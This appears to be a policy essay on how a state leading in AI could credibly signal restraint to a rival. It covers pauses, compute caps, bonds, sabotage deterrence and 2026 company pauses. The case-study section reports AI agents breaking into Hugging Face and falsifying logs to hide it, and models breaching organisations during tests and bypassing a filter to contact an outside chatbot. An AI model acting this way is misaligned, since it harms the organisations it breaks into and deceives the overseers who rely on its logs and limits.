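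Boris Yeltsin's case is clearer. In January 1992 he promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish the biological weapons programme and dismiss the officers who had run it. The officers kept their posts, and that September the American and British governments said the work was continuing. Yeltsin then agreed to let foreigners into the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames Yeltsin's lack of interest as much as the army's resistance, though the cause made little difference to the governments Yeltsin had reassured.

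### Telling the causes apart

A government that has shown restraint and received nothing in return usually can't tell why. The four main explanations call for different responses.

| Why restraint failed | Evidence from these cases | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The signal was too cheap | The United States gave up satellite tests it had no plans to hold | Limits on the missiles themselves |
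| The receiver's belief was set | The KGB went on describing an American programme that it could not find | Access for Soviet scientists before 1972, and no false reports |
| The receiver was hostile | Soviet planners could gain from biological weapons even if Nixon was honest | Inspections and penalties, not further gestures |
| The receiver could not respond at home | Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, but its officers stayed | Steps that his own officials could not block |

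More than one explanation can be true of the same case. The Soviet programme had supporters who stood to profit from it, scientists who believed the briefings and, later, leaders who could not or would not shut it down. Nixon also gave up fairly little to send his signal. A greater sacrifice might have persuaded some of the scientists, but it would probably not have moved Ovchinnikov or Smirnov.

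The satellite case is easier to identify as a signal that required little sacrifice, but Russia and China might also have rejected an offer that required more. Only making such an offer could have shown whether they would.

A rival can also exploit restraint for years before other states find out. An anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 was one warning, but Western governments had no insider's account of the programme until the 1989 defection, nearly twenty years after Nixon's announcement. By keeping its defensive research and its nuclear weapons, the United States had limited the harm that such a deception could do.

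## What could a state leading in AI give up that a rival would believe?

When Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, he gave up weapons that his own officials thought nearly useless, and Moscow had no reliable way to check that the work had stopped. A state leading in AI could easily make the same two mistakes. Four tests help to judge anything it might offer:

- Would a hostile state lose more by it than a benign one?
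- Can the rival observe it?
- Can the leading state undo it once its lead is decisive?
- Can the leading state afford it?

A step that fails the first test can still reassure a rival if it leaves the leading state unable to dominate that rival, whatever the leading state's intentions. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Their proposals concern restraint in how a state uses AI, and they leave aside plans to slow AI development or forgo superintelligence.

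### Pausing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States is 12 months ahead of China in AI, and that either country would need the most powerful systems to itself for 9 months to build weapons it could use to dominate the other.

Suppose the United States leads China by 12 months and needs a lead of at least 9 months to dominate it. A 2-month pause would leave a 10-month lead, which is still enough, so a hostile American government would agree to the pause to look peaceful. A 6-month pause would cut the lead to 6 months, too short for any American government to dominate China, whatever its intentions. Any pause of more than 3 months and less than 12 would remove the option of domination and still leave the United States ahead.

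China might learn nothing about American intentions from the longer pause. With the payoffs used earlier, a hostile United States that expected an attack unless it paused would lose 10 by refusing and nothing by agreeing, so it would pause just as a benign one would. China would still be safer, because the United States would have lost the ability to dominate it. If China were not threatening to attack, a hostile United States would refuse the pause to keep its chance of domination, and the refusal would reveal its hostility.

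In practice, China would know neither number. If it feared that 5 months of exclusive possession might be enough, the United States would have to pause for more than 7 months to reassure it.

The United States could also make up lost time. If its researchers kept improving their methods while the data centres stood idle, they might regain 4 of the 6 months soon after training resumed, bringing the lead back to 10 months. A hostile US government could instead sabotage the Chinese programme, and a 3-month delay would restore the 9-month lead it needed.

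A pause is hard to undo in one respect, because China would keep what it learned during it. But Patell and Guest point out that a small lead in AI could grow into a much larger one, because better systems help to build their successors. Faster research might also shorten the 9 months needed to turn a lead into weapons. A pause taken well before that stage therefore removes less of the danger than you would expect from its length.

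### Capping computing power

A state could limit how much computing power its developers use. The most advanced systems need data centres that cost billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that these data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. A rival could therefore check a cap on large data centres more easily than a promise about software.

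Computing power is an imperfect measure of progress, though. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised senior American officials when it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than American companies spent on their leading models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving.

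Any fixed cap on computing power would become less restrictive as AI methods improved. Suppose a cap allows a quarter of the computing power needed to build a dangerous system, and each year new methods halve the amount needed. After two years, developers could build the system without breaking the cap. To keep the cap effective, the government would have to lower it every year, while businesses were asking for more computing power.

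The cap would also be more reassuring if it applied to building data centres rather than to using chips, because it would take longer to reverse. A government that told companies to leave half their chips switched off could reverse the order in a day, much as President Bush could have put his bombers back on alert. If the data centres had not been built, the government would first have to find the land, electricity and chips for them.

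### Going without particular capabilities

A cap on computing power would also hold back medicine and business, so a state might prefer to give up only the abilities that frighten its rival, such as designing new weapons or mounting devastating cyberattacks.

Patell and Guest doubt that developers can yet build capable AI systems without dangerous abilities. These abilities tend to appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to find and remove them. Some engineers propose chips with built-in limits on what AI systems can do, but the technology may take several years to develop. Even a system that could not design weapons might contribute to general science that other people could use to design them.

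The leading state could also go without the weapons needed for a disarming strike. In Pimpale's account, these are cheap interceptors, radar satellites and underwater drones that track submarines. The United States could limit all of them if it wanted only to deter attacks, because its own nuclear missiles would still protect it, but not if it planned to disarm China. Gorbachev's removal of river-crossing units was informative for the same reason.

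There is some precedent for such restraint. Patell and Guest note that the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces more for stability than for winning a nuclear war. A rival could count satellites and interceptor sites, but underwater drones would be much harder to count. A benign state that held back would lose some protection against a small or accidental missile attack. The greatest weakness is that a state with very capable AI might quickly build the weapons it had forgone once it changed its mind.

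### Writing sovereignty into AI systems

Patell and Guest suggest starting restraint in use with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Developers could write the same principle into their specifications and train their systems to refuse any request that would violate it.

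A hostile government could copy this step without giving up much, because it could order a different version for its own use. Patell and Guest also warn that training doesn't reliably make AI systems follow their specifications. Users often get around refusals, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply train the refusals away.

The principle would also have to carry over from one AI system to the next. A system that would never help to attack China might still help to build a successor that would. Developers could try to make each system refuse to build an unrestricted successor, but such a system would also resist their attempts to correct its mistakes. This technique could also lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

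Rules inside the government could make the promise somewhat stronger. The United States could limit access to unrestricted versions, audit every removal of a restriction and change the specification only through a public procedure. Breaking the promise would then take longer and involve more people, some of whom might object or tell a newspaper.

### Limiting the president

Patell and Guest also want Congress to have a larger role in any decision to launch a first strike, by which they mean an attack, nuclear or not, intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

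The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking. Under the War Powers Resolution they must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. Officials argued in 2011 that American air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", and in 2018 that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration likewise held that it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

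A new law would have to avoid such gaps. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so it could fall outside that definition.

Covert action is even harder to control. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or give no notice and explain later "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest fixed deadlines and notice to more committees.

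The US defence secretary can restrict information about some of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes to a few members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. The government could refuse to allow this for weapons derived from AI. It could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.

These laws would hinder a hostile president more than a benign one, which counts slightly in their favour. China could read the laws but, without access to secret briefings, would not know whether the president was obeying them. Congress might also favour the attack. A later majority could repeal the laws, perhaps just when AI had made domination possible.

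### Promising not to attack the rival's AI

Mazarr wants both countries to formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States could adopt this as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem, but thinks they could support further steps.

The value of a pledge not to sabotage China depends on the size of the US lead. In the earlier example, a hostile United States needed a lead of 9 months. If it were 12 months ahead, it would have no need for sabotage and would lose nothing by making the pledge. If it were only 6 months ahead, sabotage might be its only way to reach 9. The pledge would therefore mean most after a pause, when it would stop the United States from using sabotage to regain the time it had given up.

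China would see a missile strike on a data centre immediately, but it might never find out who had corrupted a training run or bribed an engineer. A hostile state that had promised to refrain from both strikes and sabotage could therefore break its promise about sabotage with little fear of exposure.

### Bonds, locked weapons and automatic penalties

All the promises about use could fail once the leading state no longer feared punishment for breaking them. Patell and Guest therefore consider three devices that might still work. They call all three speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

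The simplest option is a bond, something valuable that the United States would hand to a third party and forfeit if it broke its promise. If the bond were money, it would be hard to decide when to return it, since a hostile government could wait for repayment and attack the next day. AI chips would avoid this problem because American companies could keep a large number of them in a country the United States does not control and use them over the internet for as long as the promise held. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

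Patell and Guest doubt that a bond large enough to match the gain from domination is politically possible. Powerful AI might also make the country so rich that a sum considered enormous today would seem trivial. They suggest raising the bond as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, to stop the attacker from taking them back by force. The United States would therefore have to strike both countries at once. In the earlier example, domination was worth 50 to a hostile state. If the host had only a 60% chance of destroying the chips in time, the chips would have to be worth 83 to deter that state.

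Another option is a weapon that can fire only in defence. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested such "active shields" in 1987. A missile might disable itself on entering another country's airspace, or a weapon might stay locked until its sensors detected an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, but these don't restrain the government that owns the weapons.

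The rival would need to know that the locks worked, that nobody could remove them and that the United States was not building unlocked replacements. Most of the arsenal would also have to be locked, or the unlocked weapons would be enough for an attack. Somebody would try to fool the sensors. An American government could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while China could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A lock that depends only on where the weapon is would be harder to fool than one that depends on who started a war.

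The last device is an automatic penalty. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to crucial military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

A false alarm could trigger the switch and leave the United States defenceless, and China might try to cause one. An emergency override would reduce that danger but would also let a hostile president escape the penalty. The United States could also avoid the penalty by building new data centres without the switch.

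Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, mentions leaving American AI facilities open to attack as a cruder form of bond. A rival that could destroy them would have less reason to fear what they might produce. But the American industry is large and spread among private companies, so it would be hard to keep it vulnerable enough, and the same vulnerability would expose it to a hostile rival. Mueller concludes that a state cannot maximize its protection and also be as vulnerable as reassurance might require.

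### How the measures compare

Earlier proposals for costly signals in AI were much less demanding. In a 2023 report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the same four kinds of cost. Their examples of tying hands include public policy statements and votes in international bodies. They suggest licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, long-term tracking of AI chips as an installment cost, and research into interpretable AI systems as a reducible cost.

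Most of these would fail the first test if the rival feared domination, because a government planning to dominate China would also want well-tested AI that its engineers understood. The CSET report also covers other purposes, such as showing that a government uses military AI responsibly and that companies release their models with care, and its examples suit those purposes better. Chip tracking is the most useful example for reassuring a rival that fears domination, because it could help that rival check a pause or a cap.

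The following table applies the four tests to the measures described above. The verdicts are rough judgements.

| Measure | Would a hostile state lose more? | Can the rival see it? | Is it hard to undo? | Can the leading state afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long pause | Yes | In part | Mostly, unless AI speeds up research | Only with a long lead |
| A cap on building data centres | Yes, if it is low enough | Yes, for large sites | For as long as building takes | At a high commercial cost |
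| Limits on weapons for a disarming strike | Yes | Mostly | Less so as AI speeds up production | Probably |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Hardly | Only the text | No | Yes |
| Closer oversight by Congress | Slightly | Only the law | No | Yes |
| A pledge not to attack the rival's AI | Only if its lead is short | Only open attacks | No | Yes |
| Chips held abroad | Yes, if they are worth enough | Yes | Only if the host can destroy them in time | Uncertain |
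| Weapons that fire only in defence | Yes | Poorly | Only if replacements are hard to build | Not with today's technology |
| Automatic penalties | Yes | Poorly | Only if every new system is covered | Not without a risk of false alarms |

A hostile successor could cancel most of the measures that a government could adopt tomorrow. Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures together would be enough. That depends on whether the measures would fail independently. If three independent measures each had an even chance of stopping a hostile government, the government would get past all three only one time in eight. But if a single vote in Congress could remove all three, having three would be no better than having one.

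Restraint in development does better on the third test, at least for a time, but it costs more.

### What the rival would have to verify

According to Patell and Guest, who draw on a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, the rival must be confident that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to dominate it. It must also be confident that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about.

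Inspectors checking the known systems would need to examine them closely, and might learn how to build better ones. They would also have to make sure nobody altered a system after inspection. To rule out hidden systems, the rival might need to track large amounts of computing power throughout the United States, which would be more intrusive still. Patell and Guest described the technology for checking AI systems as "relatively nascent" in February 2026.

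In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that recent work on checking the location of chips and on using AI to inspect data centres was at an early stage but promising. Both methods deal with hardware. A pause in training would be harder to check than a cap on construction, because a busy data centre looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a new system.

AI Frontiers is more pessimistic. It warns that a government monitoring chips and buildings could mistake a national cloud-computing scheme for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a new algorithm. Progress could also happen in many places at once and faster than intelligence agencies can follow.

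But verification does not have to be perfect. Suppose China sees a 20% chance that the United States has a secret project aimed at dominating it and, as in the earlier example, would choose war over waiting at anything above 10%. If inspectors would find such a project 70% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to 7%, and China waits. If better algorithms let the project fit into smaller buildings, so that inspectors would find it only 30% of the time, the same report of finding nothing lowers the chance only to 15%, and China would choose war.

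China's task may also be easier than these problems suggest. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese intelligence can watch American laboratories more easily than American intelligence can watch Chinese ones, because American companies compete in public and have poor security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect major breakthroughs to stay fairly visible as long as companies lead the work. But spies and press releases are better at showing that something exists than that it doesn't, as the Soviet search for American biological weapons illustrates.

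A rival can't tell what a government is doing with its companies' products just by observing the companies. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a country's peaceful intentions are harder to read when its companies answer to the state and its civilian and military industries are closely connected. He studied how Washington views China, but the argument also applies to how Beijing views the United States. Patell and Guest cite research by W. Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as part of American state power.

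Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on different hardware or under different safety rules. They picture a group of leading states and companies agreeing on common standards. The United States could adopt such measures first, which would make it easier to see what its armed forces had deployed. But a state could still use civilian systems secretly, and a hostile one would have good reason to make most of its military AI recognisable and hide the rest.

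### The case for sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja think this sort of restraint would fail because states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful purposes. They favour mutual assured AI malfunction, a plan that Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner sole control of superintelligence.

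The threat of sabotage can work even if states don't trust each other, because a state that expected to lose its AI project if it tried to dominate the others might not try. Hendrycks and Khoja expect countries to consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and want them to do it in an orderly way. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and start with mild interference. Fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors, would be one clear reason to intervene. Countries would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that the protection looked like a bid for power.

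Mazarr objects that the threat isn't believable. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks only nuclear weapons could destroy them all. Neither government could reliably tell when the other was close to superintelligence, so each might wrongly think the moment had come, or miss it. A country that reached superintelligence before the other side struck could also prevent the attack. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which mistakes start wars.

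Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their plan. They also say that most forecasters expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. This fairly answers the charge that their plan creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a rival could recognise the right moment. The political scientist Erica Lonergan doubts the premise and, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), treats the plan as an example of exaggerated claims about military AI.

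Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about trust is also too strong. Patell and Guest object that it ignores the possibility of building trust through restraint. An uncertain rival doesn't need proof of good intentions. But the claim is better supported for a rival that is sure of American superiority, since Patell and Guest agree that promises about how the United States would use that superiority would then probably not be enough.

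The two approaches conflict most directly over Mazarr's pledge. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the sabotage plan, calls for the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The United States could hardly do that and also reassure China that it would leave Chinese AI alone. Mazarr's own proposal to hide, disperse and protect American AI facilities raises a similar difficulty. China might see this as ordinary caution, or as an attempt to remove its last means of stopping the United States. Mueller thinks many such protections would threaten nobody, which is probably true as long as China is not relying on sabotage for its safety.

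Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections, and doubt that anyone would agree to a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. If China could stop an American project that resumed in secret, it would risk less by believing that the US had paused.

### Falling behind and giving away secrets

The most common objection unrelated to credibility is that the leading state would lose its lead. Mazarr himself insists that the United States keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. In the pause example, the United States could pause for 6 months and still be 6 months ahead, but if its true lead was only 4 months, the same pause would put China 2 months ahead. A government that overestimates its lead could therefore lose it by accident. A government with a short lead also has less need to pause, because it is less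 able to dominate others.

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen quote the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy as declaring that AI "will decide the future of military power". A government that believes this will not easily give up any of its lead. Lonergan and Jensen ask whether AI might instead reward a foreign policy that uses power sparingly, but their subject is American strategy as a whole, and a government could follow their advice without slowing its AI development.

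*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race or slow down. These measures would do little to show good intentions, because a hostile state would want the same protection. They could still help indirectly by making restraint less risky for the United States.

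The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries that slowing down would prolong what she sees as the most dangerous period, the one before AI reaches human ability across most work, when governments must guess how far their rivals have come. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage answers in the same collection that racing makes companies neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI improves. Kreps's argument is strongest against a secretive pause. If the United States let others see what it had stopped and what it had already built, a pause would still lengthen the period, but governments would have less to guess about.

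Openness also has risks. If the Pentagon suddenly published rules for weapons invented by AI, China might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready and speed up its own programme. Patell and Guest acknowledge this danger but think the benefit would probably outweigh it, because the rules would be fairly weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Governments could reduce the risk by adopting the rules before they have any such weapon to conceal. The CSET report adds that governments must decide whether to reveal a capability, how, and through which channels.

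A rival might also respond to an offer of restraint by asking for more. Patell and Guest worry that once the United States could bind itself convincingly, other countries would press it to make promises it should refuse. Although a promise to respect China's sovereignty would not affect American alliances, a bond would affect them if China could trigger its forfeiture over any dispute in Asia. The United States would therefore have to define a breach before it sent any chips abroad.

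## Do pauses by American AI companies reassure China?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, each paused part of their work. No public evidence suggests that this reassured China. There are no reports of a Chinese laboratory or ministry pausing in return, and the two governments' new talks on AI seem to result more from accidents and trade diplomacy than from restraint.

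### What the companies held back

Both companies had lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They then falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

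Much of the training the companies then held back was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
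| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Security and alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | Agents that got past its controls |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Unclear | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

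OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent got past a filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

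The American industry as a whole never stopped, and new models kept coming out in the meantime. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its paused training, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's broadest pause.

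### Anthropic's policy and Amodei's essay

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous systems, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

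The change shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise when breaking it carries no penalty. It also means that any pause would last only while the company is well ahead. That condition is reasonable for a company afraid of losing to a less careful competitor, but it does little to reassure a country that fears the lead itself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved some way back towards restraint on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta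 implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

Amodei also argued for keeping the American lead and the limits on selling chips to China. If American companies slowed down while the limits slowed their Chinese competitors at least as much, China would be no closer to catching up. His proposal could make AI development safer for everyone, including China, without reducing the United States' ability to dominate China.

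### Why Beijing could learn little from the pauses

Companies announced these pauses, but the American government decides whether to use AI against China. A company that gives up revenue to fix a dangerous model reveals something about its own priorities but very little about the President's. Chinese observers may not distinguish between American companies and the government, since Chinese military researchers have counted Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. But if observers treat the companies as part of the state, they will weigh the pauses against what the President says.

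A Chinese official would have had to ignore the Trump administration's public position to take an American company's pause for national policy. President Trump said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The same day, he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors but not the speed of development. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese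 models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The stated purpose of the pause was safety and security, and even a president who planned to dominate China would willingly wait two weeks for agents that obeyed him. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks the United States is equally likely to be benign or hostile. If companies would pause after such accidents 90% of the time under a benign government and 85% of the time under a hostile one, seeing a pause would raise Beijing's estimate that the United States is benign from 50% to about 51%.

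The pauses also lacked the advance notice and the invitation to respond that Osgood recommended. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August as something it had already done, and neither company is reported to have asked China for anything. China's failure to reciprocate is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to an invitation.

Outsiders could also check very little. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, but a report on an attack cannot show whether a company later stopped training. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The model may have done the work before the September pause, so OpenAI did not necessarily break the pause. But the manuscripts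 show that a company can have considerable capabilities that a foreign government has never seen, and that it keeps them even if it shelves a public release.

The pauses were also short. In the earlier example of a 12-month lead, only a pause of more than three months made China safer. Even if OpenAI's September pause had continued without a break, it would have lasted little more than two months by early December. Its American competitors were free to carry on during that time. Both companies could resume whenever they judged it safe.

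New restrictions on China also worked against any reassurance. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting such data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Losing even part of that could slow China more than a pause of a few weeks slowed OpenAI. Kim's survey found that alarming moves affect people more than conciliatory ones, and the restrictions were probably also the larger move.

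### What the pauses might still reveal

Shelving GPT-6.1 probably had some downside for OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at about the same time, and companies raising money rarely like to admit that a new product won't stay within its limits. So Chinese engineers could reasonably conclude that the problem was real and that their own agents might develop it. That might make them more careful, even if they learned nothing about American intentions.

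The accidents could also lead China to expect the United States to take longer to turn its lead into military dominance, because a government can hardly plan a disarming strike around agents that ignore their instructions. China would then need less reassurance to keep waiting, as it would after an American slowdown. Because this effect comes from the failures, it would fade as the companies fixed them.

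The same failures could also make China feel less secure, even if it believed everything the companies had published. An agent that escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese network could look like an attack by the American government.

The US government seems to have been willing to let the companies stop, which is slight evidence as well, because a government racing for dominance might have pressed them to continue. But a pause of only a few weeks gave it little reason to intervene. Amodei's outside evaluators could eventually tell a rival more, because they would see what a company was training, but they would have to publish their findings and China would have to trust them.

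### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have spoken often about AI since September, but none of the statements described here mentions the pauses. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through a government dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that he called this part of building a relationship of "strategic stability". When a reporter asked whether China was giving up its broader approach to AI governance for Washington's narrower interest in safety and warnings, he answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

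Other statements were mostly complaints about American policy. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said on 7 November that it was foolish to treat such an advanced field with fear, suspicion and antagonism, as 吳 reported in *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*. He wanted both sides to stop defining national security too broadly. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged countries not to form closed blocs, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. After the new chip rule, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

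Chinese laboratories showed no sign of slowing down. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, three days after OpenAI announced its first pause, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). In September the electronics company Xiaomi released new models after scaling up its reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Both companies had presumably planned their releases well in advance, so the releases don't show that anyone considered the American pauses and rejected them.

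It is not clear what analysts at state-linked institutes made of the pauses. The most relevant institute is probably the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. Public silence is poor evidence of what people think privately. For example, outsiders learned what Gorbachev had told the Politburo about his troop cuts only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

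If Chinese leaders were unmoved, one likely reason is that they don't feel far behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has less to fear from the American lead. It also has little reason to stop when an American company does, because each pause helps it catch up.

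### The dialogue and the incident channel

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House did not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

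The channel came out of trade diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent, who leads American relations with China, pursued it with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places the AI discussions within economic and trade consultations.

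Those talks took place on 19 and 20 September, so OpenAI's broader pause later that week could not have prompted them. The August pauses came before the talks and could have prompted them, but in these reports no official on either side gives the pauses as a reason for talking.

The accidents better explain why the two governments wanted a channel. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission, as OpenAI's agents had done. The accidents also led to the pauses, so the pauses and the talks could easily have happened within the same few months without either causing the other. The companies probably helped the talks more by admitting the accidents than by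 stopping work, because the admissions gave both governments concrete cases to discuss.

The channel could still make later restraint easier to believe. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. If American companies had to report incidents to the US government, and it shared some of those reports with China, China would no longer depend entirely on company announcements. Neither government has said publicly that it will do this.

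### What the November round produced

The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. They also had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is still no public report of a separate session of the dialogue.

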